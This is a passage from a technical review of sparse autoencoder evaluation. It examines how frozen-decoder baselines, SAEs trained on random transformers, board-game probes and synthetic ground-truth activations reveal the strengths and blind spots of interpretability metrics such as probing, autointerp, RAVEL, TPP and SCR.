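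Two SAE designs, five frozen variants and three layers give 30 comparisons per metric. Korznikov and colleagues ran a one-sided Welch test on each, which checks whether the trained average is higher by more than the variation between seeds would explain. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues write that about a quarter of the probing and editing gaps aren't significant, but these counts put the figure at 19 of 60, nearly a third.

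A gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good, especially with three seeds. For BatchTopK at layer 19, the trained SAE scored 0.806 on probing and the soft-frozen decoder 0.758. The difference of 0.048 isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.13, so the trained SAE could well be much better. The direction of the gaps is more informative. The trained average is higher in all 30 comparisons on probing, with one latent or with five, and in 28 of 30 on causal editing. (These aren't 30 independent results, because five baselines share each trained SAE.)

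The paper also reports gaps as percentages of the trained SAE's raw score, which makes them look small. In the example, the soft-frozen decoder is 6% behind by that measure but 16% behind when scores are measured from chance. An uninformative SAE scores 0.5, so the trained SAE is 0.306 above chance and the soft-frozen decoder is 0.258 above. A failed training run on Llama supports the 0.5 figure. The JumpReLU frozen decoder with covariance-based vectors collapsed to an explained variance of 0.000, and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.500 with one latent and with five.

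Explained variance has a similar problem, because close scores can correspond to quite different errors. In the table, the soft-frozen SAE scores 0.785 and the trained SAE scores 0.852, so they leave 21.5% and 14.8% of the variance unexplained. The soft-frozen SAE's error is about 45% larger.

The causal editing results at layer 19 and on Llama are not very informative, because even the trained SAEs barely worked there. They scored between 0.511 and 0.533, while an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The frozen SAEs scored between 0.482 and 0.521. The collapsed SAE on Llama scored 0.485, about the same as most of the other frozen baselines.

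A likely reason is that the edits come too late in the network. By these layers, the model may already have copied information about Paris from the token "Paris" to later tokens, in which case changing that token would have little effect. The collapsed SAE's result fits this explanation, since the score stayed near 0.5 even though the SAE replaced the token's activation with little more than an average.

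These settings also account for 12 of the trained SAEs' 20 significant wins on causal editing. The differences there are only 0.02 to 0.05, and they are significant because the scores hardly vary between seeds. The other eight wins are better evidence because they come from layer 12, where the trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the benchmark had room to separate good SAEs from bad ones. The two soft-frozen decoders, one for each SAE design, were the only baselines that weren't significantly worse at that layer.

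### Encoder-only metrics need a frozen encoder

Sparse probing and autointerp use only the latents' activations. An SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so a high score on these metrics means that an encoder can learn useful latents even with random decoder vectors, not that a random SAE would do well.

The frozen encoder, in which only the threshold can adapt, is the relevant control for these metrics. On one-latent probing, the trained SAE beat the frozen encoder significantly in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.18. The frozen encoder still scored well above 0.5, as a random projection does. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' strong probing scores to the number of latents, arguing that among tens of thousands, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

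Autointerp shows a larger difference. The experimenters sampled 200 latents from each SAE, leaving out those that almost never activate. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent and used it to classify 100 new passages, 50 that activate the latent and 50 that don't, so chance is 0.5.

The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.88 on this test and the fully trained one 0.90. The experimenters ran autointerp only once per SAE, so this difference has no error bar. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, and the rest were well below the averages of the other two SAEs. The latents above 0.7 are clearly better than guessing, because 70 correct answers out of 100 is four standard deviations above chance. So random encoder weights do produce some latents that a language model can describe.

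The paper also gives examples of interpretable latents from the baselines, including latents for measurements and quantities, future events and deadlines, and kindness and other good qualities in people. These examples come from the highest-scoring latents in the sample, so they show that partly random SAEs contain some interpretable latents, but not that such latents are typical.

### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

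The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest evidence that random SAEs match trained ones, at least on autointerp and causal editing. Shi and colleagues say its decoder vectors "barely move" from their random start. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that start allows a vector to rotate by 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

Let $r_j$ be the random starting direction of latent $j$, with length 1. A decoder vector at the limit can be written as

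$$d_j = 0.8\,r_j + 0.6\,u_j$$

where $u_j$ also has length 1 and is perpendicular to $r_j$. The constraint fixes the first term but lets training choose $u_j$ freely. Suppose the language model has a feature with direction $f$. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to $f$, so training can turn $u_j$ to point along $f$. The cosine between the decoder vector and the feature is then

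$$d_j \cdot f = 0.8\,(r_j \cdot f) + 0.6\,(u_j \cdot f) \approx 0 + 0.6$$

Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is nearly 30 times the typical chance value. Among 73,728 latents, the best-aligned one starts with a cosine of about 0.09 and can reach 0.67.

Several latents together can do even better. Suppose $N$ latents all turn towards the same feature, and the SAE activates them equally. Their feature components add up, while their random components point in different directions and partly cancel. The cosine between the sum and the feature is about

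$$\frac{0.6\,N}{\sqrt{(0.6\,N)^2 + 0.64\,N}}$$

This is 0.6 for one latent, 0.83 for four, and 0.92 for ten. An SAE with 160 active latents per token could therefore represent a feature quite accurately even though no single decoder vector aligns closely with it. RAVEL allows an edit to copy many latents at once, so such an SAE could also do well on causal editing.

Korznikov and colleagues argue from a probability bound that the soft-frozen decoder can't have learned meaningful directions. They consider a feature with a random direction and ask how likely it is that some decoder vector could turn to point exactly at it. This requires the feature to lie within a cosine of 0.8 of one of the $m$ starting directions. In $n$ dimensions the probability is at most

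$$m\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n \times 0.8^2}{2}\right)$$

which is about $5 \times 10^{-316}$ for $n = 2{,}304$ and $m = 73{,}728$. The calculation is correct, but it rules out only an exact match. A decoder vector that can't reach the feature can still turn most of the way towards the limit of 0.6 or so, and the bound says nothing about such partial matches. It therefore doesn't show that the SAE learned nothing.

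The result counts against steering with a single latent's decoder vector, which relies on that vector pointing along the labelled feature. In a soft-frozen SAE, at least 64% of the vector's squared length lies along its random starting direction. If a soft-frozen SAE gets the same causal editing score as an ordinary one, the score can't show that individual decoder vectors are accurate.

### Lazy training

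Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen decoder to test whether ordinary SAEs undergo lazy training. In lazy training, which is known to occur in large neural networks, the loss falls a long way while each weight stays close to its starting value, because many small changes add up. The researchers suspect that an SAE's random decoder vectors already provide a rich dictionary, and that training mostly teaches the encoder to select from it. They don't claim to have confirmed this mechanism.

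The evidence comes from a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160. After 5% of training, its explained variance was already 0.80, and most decoder vectors were still close to their starting directions. Explained variance was 0.82 after 10% of training and 0.86 at the end.

The paper doesn't follow the decoder vectors beyond this point, so they may have moved much further in the remaining 90% of training, when the unexplained variance fell substantially, from 18% to 14%. The paper is also inconsistent about how close the vectors stayed, putting the typical cosine near 1 in one place and near 0.8 in another. The difference matters because at 0.8, a vector can already have a component of 0.6 along a feature.

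The table shows the results of an experiment with stricter limits on the BatchTopK SAE at layer 12, along with the angle and free component that each limit allows. The last row repeats the result for the frozen decoder with uniform starting directions, which is the same SAE with no freedom.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest angle | Free component | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
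|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No limit (fully trained) | any | any | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen decoder) | 0° | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The paper compares only the first four rows. Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95 clearly lowers explained variance but has much less effect on probing and causal editing. The paper concludes that these two metrics are not sensitive enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

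The last row suggests another reading, that the small free component of the decoder vectors contains something useful. Letting the vectors turn by just 18 degrees raises the causal editing score from 0.562 to 0.681, about three quarters of the way from the frozen decoder to the trained SAE, and closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance. Probing doesn't improve in the same way, as one would expect of a metric that doesn't use the decoder.

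This doesn't prove that the free components point towards real features. They might only be turning towards the directions in which activations vary most, which would improve reconstruction without matching particular features. The covariance-based frozen decoder is some evidence against this explanation. Its random vectors are already weighted towards those directions, which raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570, but its causal editing score is no higher than that of the uniform version. One could test this directly by subtracting the starting direction from each decoder vector and checking whether the remainder $u_j$ matches a known feature, for example on artificial activations.

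### Why a frozen decoder does better than a shuffled one

On causal editing at layer 12, SAEs with frozen random decoder vectors scored between 0.55 and 0.59, while the permuted decoder that Chanin tested at the same layer scored 0.29. This may seem surprising, because the permuted vectors come from a trained SAE.

The encoder was trained to fit the frozen random decoder. It activates a set of latents on "Paris" because their random vectors add up to something close to the activation for "Paris". Shuffling the decoder's vectors breaks this fit, so the reconstruction is badly wrong before the experimenters edit anything.

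A good fit also makes the edits work. If the experimenters copied every latent from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the result would be the SAE's reconstruction of "Tokyo", whatever the individual decoder vectors meant. To change only the country, RAVEL trains a mask to select a suitable subset of the latents. There are so many subsets of 73,728 latents that the random vectors in one of them may add up to roughly the right change.

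The layer-12 results for both SAE designs fit this account. The two SAEs that explained about 0.1 or less of the variance scored 0.40 and 0.42 on causal editing. Those that explained between 0.43 and 0.61 scored between 0.55 and 0.64. The soft-frozen and fully trained SAEs, which explained between 0.79 and 0.85, all scored between 0.72 and 0.74. Causal editing thus seems to depend heavily on reconstruction until the reconstruction is good enough, after which improving it doesn't help. This would explain how the soft-frozen decoder can tie with the trained SAE on editing despite its larger reconstruction error.

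Reconstruction isn't the only influence on causal editing scores, though. Among BatchTopK SAEs with uniform directions, those with a frozen encoder explain only slightly more variance than those with a frozen decoder (0.475 and 0.430) but score clearly higher on causal editing (0.641 and 0.562). Their decoder vectors are trained, which may make their edits more precise.

### Tests that trained SAEs clearly win

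If random vectors can do well when many are used together, a test that limits how many are used should reveal this. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, ran such a test on GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". The researchers try to change one property of the sentence inside the model, such as the name of the person who receives the book.

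They start from the activation $a_s$ on the original sentence and the activation $a_t$ on a sentence in which that property is different. They may remove some latents that are active on the first sentence (the set $R$) and add some that are active on the second (the set $A$), but no more than $k$ in total. A step-by-step search looks for the choice that minimises

$$\Big\lVert a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i d_i - a_t \Big\rVert_2$$

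where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the latents' activations on the two sentences. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the same answer as it would if the experimenters had inserted $a_t$ itself. The limit $k$ was 2, 4 or 6 in the main tests.

Makelov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had a frozen random decoder, all trained on the same sentences of this type. The SAEs with frozen decoders performed much worse. A single random decoder vector contains only a small part of any property, so six of them can't change much. RAVEL's score, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many latents an edit uses.

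In the same experiment, ordinary SAEs trained on general web text, which are closer to those researchers normally use, did no better than the frozen SAEs. The experimenters often had to change 32 or more of the ordinary SAEs' latents to have a noticeable effect. The comparison favored the frozen SAEs, which were trained on the test sentences, and the experimenters didn't tune any of the SAEs thoroughly. The fair control would have been an SAE trained on web text with a frozen decoder.

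Fully trained SAEs also reconstruct their inputs clearly better than SAEs with a random decoder outside language models. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on two sets of vectors, AlphaEarth and Tessera, that summarise a year of satellite images for each ten-metre square of land. Their control has a frozen random decoder and a trained encoder, with 1,024 latents, of which 16 are active on average. On AlphaEarth, the trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variance unexplained and the control left 22%. On Tessera, the figures were 8.4% and 47%.

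On measures of interpretability, the control did as well as the trained SAEs. Benson and colleagues counted how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each latent could detect, and called a latent specific if it detected at most one. In a trained SAE, 88% of the latents were specific, compared with 89% in the control. The median entry of the original AlphaEarth vectors detected 12 groups, so without the control, the 88% would have suggested that training had made the latents specific.

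The scores are so similar because the measure mostly reflects sparsity. A latent counts as detecting a group if its AUC for one of the group's classes is at least 0.65. Suppose a latent is either on or off, and is on for a share $a$ of the pixels in a class and a share $b$ of the other pixels. Its AUC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

so it needs $a - b$ to be at least 0.3. But with 16 of 1,024 latents active at a time, the average latent is on for only 1.6% of pixels. Most latents therefore can't detect any group, whatever their decoder vectors are. In the trained SAE, 80% of the latents detected none and only 8% detected exactly one.

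Two other measures of specificity slightly favoured the trained SAEs. For example, 140 map classes had at least one matching latent in the trained SAE, compared with 129 in the control, though this compares only one run of each. Benson and colleagues conclude that sparsity alone makes the latents specific, and that learning the decoder vectors mainly improves reconstruction.

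## What happens when the language model itself is random?

An SAE trained on a language model with random weights can get about the same autointerp score as an SAE trained on a real one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found this in models of five sizes and published the result at ICLR 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Like the random-weight checks on saliency maps, their experiment randomises the model being studied. The SAE itself trains normally, whereas frozen baselines randomise part of it. Because the random model has learned nothing, the experiment tests whether a good score is evidence that the latents reveal something the language model learned.

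### Three random models and a noise control

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Before its first layer, a language model looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The five versions of each model differ in their embeddings and in the rest of their weights:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
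| Step 0 | Random | Random, as they were before training began |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

In the first four versions, a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, even if that embedding is random. In the noise control, a token such as "vegetables" gets a different random vector each time it occurs.

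The experimenters trained TopK SAEs, in which exactly 32 latents are active on each token, on 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE has 64 latents per activation dimension, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. They trained an SAE for every layer of the small models and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B.

### The fuzzing score

For each SAE, the experimenters picked 100 latents at random. As in SAEBench's autointerp, a language model (here the open Llama 3.1 70B) described each one. The same model then tested each description by a method called fuzzing. It was given new passages with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent. They did in some passages but not in others.

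The score is the AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC used for probes, so guessing scores 0.5.

Fuzzing is easy when a latent responds to a single word. If the description is "the word 'vegetables'", the judge only has to check whether that word is marked. In SAEBench's autointerp, the judge instead has to pick which passages activate the latent. Heap and colleagues also ran this kind of test, called detection, and again got similar curves for trained and random models.

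### Scores by layer and model size

The main results are curves for 100 latents per SAE, and the random models' curves lie much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. An appendix lists scores for Pythia-6.9B, for two latents from each of eight layers in each version. Each figure in the table averages these scores over eight latents, so differences of less than about 0.1 may be chance.

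| Version of Pythia-6.9B | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Over all eight layers, the trained model's latents score 0.85 on average and those of the three random models score 0.86. In the later layers, the trained model scores lower than every random one. Heap and colleagues note the same decline in their curves for the trained model, which are based on many more latents, so it probably isn't due to the small sample here.

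Learned embeddings don't explain the random models' scores, which average 0.87 over all layers whether the embeddings are kept or randomised.

The pattern across layers varies with model size. Scores fall towards the later layers in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but don't fall overall in the 1-billion-parameter model. Larger models also score higher in every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger models' SAEs have more latents, so each latent can be more specific. Another of their experiments counts against this explanation. They trained an SAE on Pythia-1B with only 4,096 latents, two per activation dimension, of which four were active at a time. Its explained variance was clearly worse than that of the SAE with 131,072 latents, but its autointerp scores were similar.

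The researchers also checked whether they had trained the SAEs long enough. Training on ten times as much text gave similar results on the two models they tried.

Reconstruction measures such as explained variance were also closer between trained and random models than between either and the noise control. The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more than the step-0 model did, perhaps because they keep the scale of the trained weights. Loss recovered is the exception because it is meaningful only for the trained model. A random model predicts the next token very badly whether it receives the original activation, the SAE's reconstruction or zeros, so the score is a ratio of meaningless differences.

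### What the noise control rules out

The noise control shows that random models don't get high scores from descriptions so vague that the judge would accept them for any passage. The control's descriptions are vague (one lists prepositions, articles, conjunctions "or other functional words"), but its latents average 0.49, which is what guessing would give.

The noise control is most usefully compared with the re-randomised model that has random embeddings, because both represent each token as a random vector. The re-randomised model uses the same vector every time a token appears, and its latents average 0.87. The noise control uses a new vector each time, and the average drops to 0.49 even though all the later weights are learned. A high score therefore requires activations that depend consistently on the text, and learned weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

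The structure of the text survives randomisation. A random network, like a random projection, responds similarly each time a word recurs, so the describer can find the pattern even though the network has learned nothing.

### Latents tied to single tokens

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random models' latents were simpler than the trained model's, in a way the scores don't measure. They tested this by asking how many different tokens each latent responds to. Take the passages that activate a latent most strongly, and let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The token entropy is

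$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0. If it is equally active on eight tokens, the entropy is $\log 8$. The values in the appendix are all below 0.75, which suggests that the researchers rescaled them so that the maximum possible value is 1.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
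| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Latents become much less tied to single tokens in the later layers of the trained model, but stay tied to them throughout the random models. Nine of the 16 latents from the trained model have an entropy above 0.37, while none of the 48 from the random models do.

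Individual latents show the difference. One latent in layer 24 of a random model responds only to "vegetables" and scores 0.96. Another responds to the token "uter" in both "commuter" and the surname "Duterte". It scores 0.90, although the two words are related only by spelling.

A latent in layer 16 of the trained model seems to respond to house numbers in European addresses. Its entropy is 0.41 because the numbers vary, but their role is the same each time, and the latent scores 0.96. Another latent, in layer 20, responds to parts of the surnames of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman, which a latent for single tokens couldn't do. It has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90.

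Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against AUROC for each latent, because high entropy alone isn't evidence that a latent is abstract, since latents from the noise control had high entropy too. Those latents had low AUROC. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower AUROC. Only the trained model had latents that were high on both measures, meaning they were active on many different tokens and still well described.

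These examples also suggest why the trained model's score falls in later layers. All five passages shown for a latent in layer 28 mention Procter & Gamble. The describer missed this and wrote that the latent responds to short fragments of words, and the latent scored only 0.71. The description was at fault, and such mistakes are more likely when a latent doesn't respond to one obvious word. An average autointerp score can therefore favour a model whose latents are simple over one whose latents are interesting.

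### Does a random network keep sparse structure or create it?

An SAE works well on activations that are sums of a few directions from a large set. It isn't obvious that a random network should produce such activations. Heap and colleagues consider two explanations: the network preserves sparse structure already in its input, or it creates that structure itself.

Preservation is easy to show for a single linear layer. Let $z$ list the strengths of the features, most of them close to zero, and let the columns of a matrix $D$ be their directions. The input is then $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, and multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

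$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W \cdot \text{noise}$$

Whether $W$ is learned or random, it changes the feature directions to the columns of $WD$ but leaves the same few features present with the same strengths.

A real network also has nonlinear steps, so the researchers passed three sparse features, compressed into two dimensions, through a small random network with a ReLU. When plotted, the inputs formed one arm for each feature. The outputs still formed arms, but with fewer points between them, a possible sign that the network was sharpening the structure.

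A larger experiment used sparse data built from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five present at a time. The control was Gaussian noise with no sparse structure but the same mean and standard deviation. The experimenters passed both through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the inputs and on the outputs. On the inputs, the SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise. On the outputs, the gap almost closed, because after passing through the random network even the noise could be reconstructed with fairly sparse activity.

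A likely reason is the ReLU, which sets about half of the hidden units to zero on each input, so every output is a sum of only some of the hidden units' directions. Heap and colleagues got a similar result with GloVe vectors, which represent words by the words that appear near them. Passing these vectors through a random network made them easier to reconstruct sparsely, and the same was true of matching noise.

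The researchers leave open which explanation matters more in a transformer, but the noise control gives a partial answer for the autointerp scores. Structure that a network creates from noise has no connection with the text, so nobody could describe it by reading passages. A high AUROC therefore requires information about the tokens to survive. This happens easily in a transformer because every layer adds its output to the activation it received, so the token's embedding is still part of the sum many layers later.

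A transformer's input is also about as sparse as it could be. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its embeddings are about 50,000 directions in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, and exactly one is active at each position. An SAE with 262,144 latents has enough latents to assign several to each token. On this account, we should expect an SAE trained on a random model to learn single-token latents.

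Structure created by the random transformer may matter more for the reconstruction measures, which don't involve the text. Feeding fresh noise into a random transformer would test this. Heap and colleagues fed noise only into the trained transformer, and the SAEs reconstructed its activations poorly.

### Tests on which random models do badly

Some earlier comparisons had reached the opposite conclusion. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights and found interpretable latents that mostly responded to single tokens. They judged the trained model's latents to be richer. That judgment agrees with the entropy results. The only disagreement is over whether an average autointerp score captures the difference.

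The clearest gap between trained and random models comes from board games. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small transformers, one trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. The lists never show the board, so each model has to infer where the pieces are. The researchers trained SAEs on each model and on a copy of it with random weights. They could use the rules of the game to compute the true board after any move and compare the SAE latents with it.

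They used two measures, coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they found the latent with the highest F1 score for each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged those scores. F1 combines precision (how often the fact is true when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the fact is true). For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that signal a fact with at least 95% precision. They then predicted the board in 1,000 other games from those latents alone, and scored the predictions by F1.

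| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAE on random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage is the weaker evidence of the two, because its floor depends on how common the facts are. If a fact is true a share $p$ of the time, a latent that is always active has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of

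$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Halfway through a game of Othello, about half the squares hold a disc, so a statement such as "this square holds a black disc" is true about a quarter of the time on average. A latent that is always active would score about 0.4. The random model's 0.27 may therefore reflect no information about the board, and the trained model's 0.52 is less impressive than it looks. Chess has twelve kinds of piece, so each such statement is true at most about 4% of the time on average, and the same latent would score only 0.08.

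The reconstruction results are much less ambiguous. A latent that is always active can't reach 95% precision unless the fact is nearly always true, and the random models scored almost zero.

The board-game result doesn't contradict the Pythia result, because the two tests measure different things. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations only at the token just before White's move. In chess notation, that move follows a move number and a full stop, so the token is almost the same each time and gives no information about the pieces. A latent tied to a single token is therefore useless on this test. To do well, the model has to combine all the earlier moves, which it learned to do in training. Fuzzing doesn't require this, so a latent for "vegetables" can get a nearly perfect score.

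By the same reasoning, a benchmark that labels ordinary texts by topic or profession may separate trained and random models poorly. Words such as "dental" identify a dentist's biography even if the model doesn't understand the sentence. The random model could conceivably even score higher on TPP. If the random model's probe for dentists relied on a few words, each with its own latent, removing ten latents might greatly reduce that probe's accuracy without affecting the other probes. A trained model may spread the same information over many more latents, so that removing ten reduces accuracy less.

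### Is the description of a random network wrong?

These results do not necessarily discredit SAEs, because a random network still computes something. If the network's activation on "vegetables" mostly records that word, then "the word 'vegetables'" accurately describes the latent. A tool that faithfully describes any network should therefore score high here too. Yona and Greenfeld raised a similar objection to the saliency checks, since an accurate map of a random network could resemble an accurate map of a trained one.

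Random transformers can do more than pass words along, which gives the point some independent support. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embedding layers of random transformers, so the models could learn only input-output mappings that their random weights already implemented. Heap and colleagues describe the resulting abilities as surprising. Structure that an SAE finds in such a network may therefore reflect what the network computes.

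Heap and colleagues have moved towards this view. Their 2025 preprint said the results suggested that SAEs give limited insight into the computations a model has learned. The ICLR version states that the results don't imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features. It criticizes only average autointerp scores, which alone don't show that a latent reflects a learned computation. The entropy results justify the change, since the SAEs did find something different in the trained model.

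Whether the random model is a fair negative control depends on the claim. It is a fair control for the claim that a latent reveals something the network learned, and for that claim the control passes. It is not a fair control for the claim that a description correctly predicts when a latent is active, because that can be true of a random network. Shi and colleagues draw a related distinction in their survey, ranking claims about a feature from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. They point out that a network does not necessarily use a feature that someone can describe well.

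If we accept this reply and treat an SAE's success on a random network as real, then similar success on a trained network may come from features that are about as simple. Most of the early-layer latents in the Pythia-6.9B sample are tied to one or two tokens, and a researcher could have predicted many of them from the vocabulary alone. The latents for house numbers and for actors' surnames are better evidence of learning, because no latent like them appears among the 48 from random models.

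## Is a benchmark that rejects the controls a good one?

A benchmark that rejects the controls is not necessarily a good one. Both of Chanin's controls scored near zero on TPP and SCR, yet he advises researchers to avoid these benchmarks. He recommends reporting sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp, even though none of them could distinguish the permuted decoder from the intact SAE. RAVEL's disentanglement score is the only metric he recommends that also rejected both controls.

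The controls test whether a benchmark scores a working SAE above a broken one, but researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare working SAEs with each other. A benchmark that gave every broken SAE a zero and every working SAE a random number between 0.2 and 0.4 would reject both controls every time, but it would be useless for choosing between working SAEs.

An experimenter must know the correct ranking of trained SAEs to check whether a benchmark reproduces it. This requires artificial activations, whose features the experimenter has chosen.

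### SAEs of known quality

*SynthSAEBench* supplies such activations. It defines 16,384 features, each with a random direction in 768 dimensions. An average of about 34 features are present in each activation, which is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by a random strength. Some features are common but most are rare, with base probabilities from 0.05% to 40%. The features also have some of the structure of real concepts. 10,880 of them form 128 trees, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together. For example, "golden retriever" could be present only if "dog" was, and "dog" and "bird" would never occur together.

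Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at each of seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because a language model presumably also has more features than any SAE has latents. He added three degraded versions of one SAE: one with random weights, one with random weights and matched L0, and one with a permuted decoder. He also included an oracle as a positive control, whose latents are exactly the 4,096 most common features.

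He measured true quality in two ways. GT-MCC, short for ground-truth mean correlation coefficient, measures the decoder. Let $f_i$ be the true feature directions and $d_j$ the decoder vectors, all with length 1. Then

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{4{,}096}\sum_{j} \lvert d_j \cdot f_{m(j)} \rvert$$

where $m$ pairs each decoder vector with a different feature so as to make the sum as large as possible. The oracle scores 1. Random decoder vectors would score at most about 0.15, because a random direction has a cosine of about that size with the nearest of 16,384 features. The trained SAEs scored between 0.56 and 0.79.

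GT-F1 measures the encoder. It pairs each latent with a feature, computes the F1 score for how well the latent's activity predicts the feature's presence, and averages over latents. Chanin describes the pairing as based on correlation. If so, shuffling the decoder leaves GT-F1 unchanged. *SynthSAEBench* instead pairs each latent with the feature closest to its decoder vector, so shuffling the decoder would greatly lower the score.

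Permuting an SAE's decoder doesn't change its GT-MCC, so GT-MCC measures true quality only for intact SAEs. A benchmark that rightly rejected the permuted decoder would seem to disagree with GT-MCC, so the comparison with GT-MCC should cover the 35 trained SAEs and leave out the controls.

### Which scores follow true quality?

Chanin built artificial versions of three evaluations. For sparse probing, he wrote 92 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both present. For TPP, he replaced the professions with 60 groups of four sibling features. For SCR, he drew nine to 12 pairs of features per run, with one wanted and one spurious feature in each pair. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so he couldn't test them this way.

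He then computed Spearman's rank correlation between each score and each measure of quality. If $D_i$ is the difference between an SAE's rank on the benchmark and its rank on true quality, and there are $n$ SAEs without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is +1 if the two orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For 35 SAEs in random order, $\rho$ has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a value within about 0.34 of zero could be chance.

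| Evaluation and setting | $\rho$ with GT-MCC | $\rho$ with GT-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 100 latents removed | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

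(The plots for TPP at 500 and SCR at 100 cover only 15 of the trained SAEs, so those two rows are probably less certain.)

Sparse probing follows decoder quality fairly well, but it saturates. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE reached more than 99% accuracy on the single-feature questions, even though their GT-MCC scores varied widely. Improving an SAE's GT-MCC from 0.7 to 0.79 might barely change its probing score.

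TPP does badly at its standard setting of ten latents. Its score is unrelated to decoder quality, and SAEs whose latents are active at the right times tend to score lower.

The case against SCR is less simple. Chanin counts an evaluation as successful if it correlates with either measure, and at ten latents SCR correlates with both. Its correlation with GT-MCC is higher than that of sparse probing on single features. But the correlation turns negative as the experimenters remove more latents, so removing 500 instead of ten can reverse the ranking. In one test, increasing the batch size used to train the probes from 16 to 64 also lowered the correlation from +0.79 to +0.54.

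SCR also fails with the positive control. At ten latents, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though it has a perfect latent for every feature in these tasks. The negative controls couldn't have revealed this fault, because they only test whether SCR gives low scores where it should.

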